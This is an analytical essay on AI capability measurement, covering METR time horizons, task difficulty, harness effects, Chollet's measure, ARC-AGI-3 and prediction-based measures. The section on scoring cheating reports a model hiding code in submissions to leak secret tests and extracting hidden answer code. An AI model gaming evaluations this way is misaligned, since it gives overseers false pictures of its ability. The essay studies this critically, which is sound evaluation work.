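On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to zero, so each doubling lowers them by about 0.4, which cuts the odds of success by a third. At 16 hours, 1.73 doublings past the 50% horizon, the curve gives a success rate of 33%.

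Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He explains that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. The horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. We would expect this if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step made the whole task fail, as in Tower of Hanoi.

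If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should also be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which was close enough to 0.322 given the noise. For Opus 4.5, the predicted 80% horizon is 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

| Task length | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
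|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Opus 4.5 therefore does worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and better on long ones, possibly because an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted curves that allow the failure rate to change and found that it declined for every model, and for people too. This persuaded Ord that the constant rate was probably wrong, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because Hamilton's typical curve for an AI agent would put its 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, well above the measured 27.

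But the curve can decline even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose that at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, 49% of two-hour tasks and 45% of three-hour tasks. The agent appears far more likely to fail in the first hour than in later ones, although its failure rate on each task is constant. This happens because the longer tasks it completes are nearly all ones with the 16-hour half-life. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

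*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of METR's form can always come from such a mixture when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is not evidence that the failure rate declines within tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If all those tasks are equally hard for it, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao used how often runs agreed in METR's data to estimate how failure rates change over the course of a task, and found no evidence that they decline. For the five strongest models on the original suite, failure rates appeared to rise.

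That result rests on assumptions the data can't confirm. One is that different runs of the same task don't share causes of failure. On METR's newer suite, the result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. A rising estimate could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

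*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varies task length directly in four families of generated tasks. A curve with a constant chance of failure at each step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped. For simple, repetitive work, this supports Ord's original idea, but the comparison didn't include a curve with a declining failure rate.

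The shape of the curve matters most to anyone who needs an agent to be reliable. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, while a constant failure rate would put it at four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

### Does human time measure difficulty for a machine?

Across METR's original suite, the logarithm of human time explains about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. This relationship is strong, but it describes averages over many models. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore closer to the share of these tasks that happen to suit the agent than to its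 chance of success on most of them.

The relationship between human time and difficulty also varies along the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

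Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons fit unseen results better than METR's. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates almost exactly matched the horizons from METR's type of curve. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of which models are more capable, and by how much, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

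How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A fix that takes a maintainer one hour could count as a one-hour task or a ten-hour task, depending on who is timed. The agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', as one would expect, since the agents didn't know the software either. METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The choice of whom to time raises Simon's question of whether memory belongs to the agent or its environment, because the maintainers already knew the software.

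Even with the right people, the times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite probably take less time than their labels indicate, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One attempt to correct for this cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

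METR calls the time a task takes humans a very imperfect proxy for difficulty, and some kinds of difficulty don't show up in it at all. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 aspects of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness affects how long a time horizon is more clearly than how fast it grows.

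### Running out of long tasks

A horizon is reliable only if the suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than it. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models' horizons were passing through in 2025. Because these tasks' topics were public, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even by accident. In a comment under another critique, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the original paper replied that good tasks are costly to make, and that the team made about as few as would give acceptable error bars.

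In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 are eight hours or longer, but only five of those have measured human times, and none is longer than 30 hours. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

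Near the end of the scale, a few tasks can change the result considerably. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the model is simply very good at a handful of optimisation problems in that group.

METR also found that improving an agent can shorten its estimated horizon. When it replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, so the fitted curve has to slope gently, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of four-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.4 with each doubling of task length, its horizon is 8 hours, but if they fall by 0.8, its horizon is 5.7 hours. Because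 there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, success on the easiest tasks affects the estimate for the hardest.

A measure of ability shouldn't penalise an agent for doing better. Using the same slope for every agent removes much of this problem. It also gave better predictions on unseen families of tasks than the other alternatives METR tried, though no choice of curve can replace results on longer tasks.

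### Scoring an agent that cheats

METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and on another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and human reviewers then decide how to score them.

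| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The model's actions are the same in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of both.

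An agent that extracts the answer has failed if the goal is what the task's designers wanted, but if the goal is whatever the scorer rewards, it has succeeded and should get full credit under the achievement reading of rationality. The model exploited a gap between METR's scoring program and what METR wanted, even though METR had set the performance measure from outside, as Russell and Norvig advise.

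METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for deciding whether to trust an agent with real work, where forged results are useless. It works less well for measuring ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If cheating were impossible, the agent might have solved anywhere from none to all of those five tasks, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

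Excluding the cheating runs gives three successes in five, or 60%, but this is a fair estimate only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't solve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

Counting cheating as success also makes the time horizon hard to interpret, because each task's length is based on how long people take to solve it honestly. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, but the hidden answer takes ten minutes to find. Finding it may take real skill, but doesn't show that an agent can do ten hours' work. The 270-hour figure is far longer than any task in the suite, but otherwise has no clear meaning as a task length.

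METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test results, which OpenAI supplied. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Rewording them might therefore change the measured horizon without making the tasks any harder.

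### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It doesn't claim that a model with a two-hour horizon can do everything a person can do in two hours.

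The method can handle different horizons in different fields by reporting one for each. A more serious problem is that human time may hardly predict success in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and success for questions about videos, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and others found human time a weak predictor of success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

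The time horizon is almost meaningless when an agent's success depends only weakly on task length. Consider an agent whose success rate rises by about five percentage points at every length around its horizon, from 50% to 55% at the horizon itself. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.4 with each doubling of task length, the horizon grows by about 40%. If they fall by only 0.05, the horizon becomes 16 times as long, and a tester could report a huge advance from a change that users would barely notice.

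Even within software, the trend depends on the tasks. Using models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 143 days on their own tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. They suspect that part of the gap comes from SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, which assume the speed of experienced maintainers and may be too short for a contractor making the easier fixes. METR also reports that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. We can infer little about most jobs from a horizon measured with such tests, because most jobs have no automatic scorer to decide when the work is finished.

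### Separate terms for model, harness and task

METR's horizon describes a model and a harness together, so a better harness can lengthen it even if the model stays the same. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the two contributions separately. They extend the simplest model from item response theory by splitting the test taker's ability in two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model + harness − difficulty))

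Suppose a model contributes 1 unit, its harness contributes 0.5, and a task has difficulty 1.5. The two contributions add up to the difficulty, so the agent succeeds half the time. On a task one unit harder, its chance of success falls to 27%, but a harness one unit better would bring it back to 50%.

Ge and colleagues first estimate difficulty from the results of many agents rather than from human time, then train a predictor to estimate it from the task itself. A language model reads the problem, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution, then rates the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialised knowledge it needs. The predictor can then estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted.

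They tested the method on four collections of programming tasks. The table shows how often it predicted a higher chance of success for a successful attempt than for a failed one, where guessing would give 50%. The simple baseline uses average success rates. The last column shows the same type of model fitted with the test results included, which is roughly the best the method could do.

| What was new | Collection | Simple baseline | Ge and colleagues' method | Fitted to all results |
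|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 71.8% | 84.0% | 94.5% |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 65.6% | 74.3% | 91.8% |
| Tasks | GSO | 71.8% | 77.8% | 91.6% |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 73.2% | 79.4% | 93.2% |
| Pairings of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 85.2% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| Pairings of model and harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.9% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Whole collection | SWE-bench Pro | 57.1% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
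| Whole collection | GSO | 63.7% | 74.3% | 91.2% |

The method predicts very well how a model will do in a harness when both are in its data but nobody has tried them together. This is good evidence that the contributions of model and harness are roughly additive, at least for these agents. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models to work with particular harnesses. The method also can't make predictions for a model or harness that isn't in its data.

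New tasks are harder to predict, and tasks from new collections are harder still. The method beats the baseline in every case, but on a new collection it closes only about a third of the gap between the baseline and the last column. Agents' results on a task are a much better guide to its difficulty than a description of the task, even one that includes the solution.

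## Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar environment efficiently

A developer could lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on tasks like the ones in METR's suite. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet makes a similar criticism of every measure of success at known tasks. He argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system enough practice, so success at the task is poor evidence of intelligence.

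Chollet's argument concerns two agents that succeed equally often in the same environment, though one may have worked out the task in an afternoon while the other already had the answers. The objection from harder environments instead concerns a single agent whose success rate differs between environments.

### Skill from knowledge and skill from practice

A programmer who writes a chess program builds knowledge of chess into it by hand. The program may play superbly, but Chollet attributes the intelligence to the programmer, who could have solved some other problem instead.

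Practice can take the place of that knowledge. A program could store the right actions for a vast number of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, copy the action from the most similar one. With enough data it could reach any level of skill at the game, but it would have no useful action to copy in a situation unlike those it had stored. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this. His example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions within days found reliable ways to win.

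Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it within part of a lifetime, using abilities that are also useful for other things. We can't assume the same of a machine that plays equally well.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require it to generalise. He calls the range of tasks its scope. In simplified notation,

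intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × Σ P(C) × G / (priors + experience)]

C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and P(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to a required level of skill, so a system that reaches that level half the time gets roughly half the credit. "Skill" is the required level, and "value" is how much the tester cares about reaching it.

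Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the remaining terms, which compare amounts of information with the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already has before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant, new information that training offers the system, added up step by step.
- **G**, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

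Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". A very short program fits both by answering "true" for anything above zero, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest program that fits an agent's past data can therefore omit information the agent needs later.

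Suppose three systems reach the same skill at the same task.

| System | Priors | Experience | G | G / (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Mostly preprogrammed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because it fails to absorb useful information and has to receive it again. All three systems would score the same on a test of skill alone.

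A system that starts with the whole solution has a G of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs. Both of our tree searchers score zero because their search procedure is built in, so neither Chollet's formula nor Wang's definition can rank them. Predicting which agent will find the goal requires a different measure.

As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate exact scores from the formula. Chollet offers it as a guide to designing tests and does not claim it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. The tree searchers partly support that doubt, although few people would call either one intelligent.

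### Difficulty without complexity

Generalisation difficulty depends on both the system and the environment. A larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes more moves, but the same short program solves every size, so the larger puzzle has almost no generalisation difficulty for a system that has learned the general method. A tiny puzzle can have a lot if its rules differ from anything the system has met. The same puzzle can also have high generalisation difficulty for one system and low for another whose developers built in more of the answer.

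Making an environment bigger or faster therefore doesn't automatically lower an agent's score. But if the agent can no longer reach the required skill, the task adds nothing to its score, so the score still depends partly on success. To compare two systems fairly, Chollet recommends using only tasks that both can learn to the same level. This keeps failures from distorting the comparison of learning speeds, but it leaves out any task that only one of them can learn.

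The score still depends on which tasks the measure covers. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet wants tests of general AI to use the range of tasks people can learn, and he acknowledges that this is a value judgement.

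### Games without instructions

Chollet also created a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, released a harder version in 2025 and an interactive one in March 2026.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the interactive version, in which an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or select a square. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there.

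The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so that players need only basic ideas about objects, space, motion and purposeful behaviour. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, and the designers consider it a mistake to build a game around one mechanism that only gets bigger. They also check that games differ. Two games are probably too similar if a single program that solves both is no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

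Automatic tests rule out games that an agent could win by luck. Random play may win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the easy opening levels. Ten members of the public then try each game, and at least two must complete every level on their first encounter with it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

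ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the rest for a competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanisms, so practice on the public ones should be of limited help.

### Counting actions

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among people who completed the level:

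level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent's score on a level is the square of the ratio between the number of actions people need and the number it uses, so if people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises an agent that tries everything until something works. An agent can earn a little extra for beating the human baseline, up to a cap, and testers stop it if it uses five times the baseline on a level. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

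| What the agent completes | Actions compared with people | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| All five levels | The same | 100% |
| The first four levels | The same | 67% |
| All five levels | Twice as many | 25% |
| The first three levels | Twice as many | 10% |

An agent that always wins can therefore score much lower than one that never finishes. The measure combines success with efficiency, so a reader who sees only a score of 25% can't tell which was lacking.

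*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning, but an agent can also save actions by finding a shorter solution. Suppose people take 60 actions on a level, 20 to learn the rules and 40 to carry out their solution. One agent might take 50 because it learns the rules in 10 and then plays as people do. Another might take 50 because it also needs 20 to learn the rules but finds a solution that takes only 30. Both get the same score, although only the first learned the rules faster than people do.

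Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so an agent can think for any length of time. The score also leaves out the priors in Chollet's formula. Because the games are private, a model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions, but we can't tell how much it practised on similar games in training. The foundation suspects that models did practise on puzzles similar to its earlier ones. While solving one of those earlier puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used their standard number-to-colour code, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

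### From 0.5% to two different scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 had 0.10%. OpenAI's launch page for its September model, GPT-6 Astra, lists far higher scores for later models: 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores up to 62.7% with the Standard harness and up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

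| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning greatly improves the score when the harness discards most of that reasoning after each move, but barely changes it when the harness keeps the reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises the comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. That comparison was widely repeated, including in TNW's own coverage.

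Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve.

Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn games like those in ARC-AGI-3 from little experience with each one. But these games have fixed rules and definite goals, and are much simpler than the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

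### Where the agent ends

If the agent is the model alone, the harness is part of the environment. Astra at maximum effort then scored 98.6% in one environment and 62.7% in the other, although the model was the same, which is what the objection from harder environments describes. If the agent also includes the harness, ARC Prize tested two agents, one of which had a much better memory.

The foundation originally preferred to test models with as little surrounding software (a "harness") as possible, arguing that a truly general system shouldn't need help designed for a particular task. Its evidence came from a harness that Duke University researchers developed using three of the public games. In a variant of another game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% with this harness, but in yet another it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that success with a specially designed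 harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. That conclusion is too strong, since the Duke researchers had no access to the full public set when they built the harness, and it worked on at least one game outside their three.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in its products and trains its models to work with them. It estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

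ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how a model performs with the memory its developer designed for it. But the same interface is harder for some models than for others. A model that relies on private reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning, much as two animals in the same wood face different tasks if only one can hear.

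Chollet's argument about buying skill gives a reasonable way to decide what counts as part of the agent. If a harness contains strategies that someone wrote after studying the games, part of its success comes from that person's work. Preserved reasoning contains only what the model worked out itself, and nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing their thoughts after each move. On this view, the Provider Adapter's memory belongs to the agent, and 99.9% is the better measure of how well Astra learns these games. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing Astra with models that used the same Standard harness.

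A further experiment makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. It wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of model and tools, since its human testers had no such tools. In Chollet's terms, however, a program that a system writes to perform a task is the product of its intelligence, so the route finder is Astra's own work even though the harness provided the ability to run code.

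### Measuring prediction instead of success

*Measuring intelligence in natural and artificial systems* (Gamez, 2021) proposes another measure, which leaves out goals. In one of its examples, a strong agent and a weak one both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only the strong one can carry out the plan. The strong agent would score higher on a reward-based measure of intelligence. Gamez also objects that a program can set itself goals that take no intelligence to achieve. If it adopts every possible pattern of ones and zeros as a goal, any sequence its environment produces will fulfil one.

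Like Hibbard's guessing game, Gamez's measure scores predictions. But agents have different senses, and it would be unfair to test a person's ability to predict smells that only a dog can detect. Gamez therefore compares an agent's predictions with its own later internal states, such as the readings of its sensors. For predicted probabilities p and actual probabilities q, the match is

match = 1 − √(½ Σ(√p − √q)²)

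A perfect prediction scores 1. If there is certainly a wall ahead, an agent that gives a wall a 90% probability scores 0.77, and one that gives it 50% scores 0.46. Randomness in the environment need not lower the score. An agent that gives heads a 50% probability on a fair coin toss scores 1, although nobody could reliably guess the result.

The measure adds up these matches over all the situations the agent can tell apart, then gives more weight to complex predictions. It estimates a prediction's complexity by how little a computer can compress it. When the measure combines several environments, it also discounts similarities between them, so two almost identical mazes together count for about as much as one.

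Gamez tested the method on a simulated agent in mazes. The agent could sense its own square and the squares in front and to either side, and could turn or try to move forward. It predicted what its sensors would show after each action, assigning equal probabilities to all possibilities when it had no relevant experience. The program first switched off learning and tried every movement in every location to find the true probabilities. It then let the agent explore and tracked how closely the agent's predictions matched those probabilities.

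The score measures what the agent can predict at a given moment, which Gamez calls crystallised intelligence. He defines fluid intelligence as the rate at which that score changes. The experiment showed that a computer can calculate both in real time for a small system, but not that either agrees with other measures of intelligence. A problem with this definition of fluid intelligence is that it falls to zero once the agent has learned everything about a maze, because the score stops rising, even if the agent would learn the next maze as quickly as before.

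The measure still depends on the environment, even though it leaves out goals. Gamez accepts that a score is relative to the set of environments in the test, and that an agent may do much better or worse in a new one. The score also depends on the choice of internal states, because a program could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step and predict them all correctly. Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the outside world.

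Chen considers prediction the most promising of six approaches to defining intelligence, but objects that it doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit the agent. In Gamez's maze, one agent could use its predictions to collect every reward while another with the same predictive score turned in circles. Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from those predictions, which he calls "gainability".

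This separates the two agents in the maze, but the problem of the rock returns: a strong agent and a weak one may predict equally well how to move it, yet the strong one gains more. If gainability means the benefit an agent receives, it depends on the agent's strength and on the benefits available in its environment. To avoid that, a tester would have to give both agents the same means to carry out their plans and decide which environments to use.
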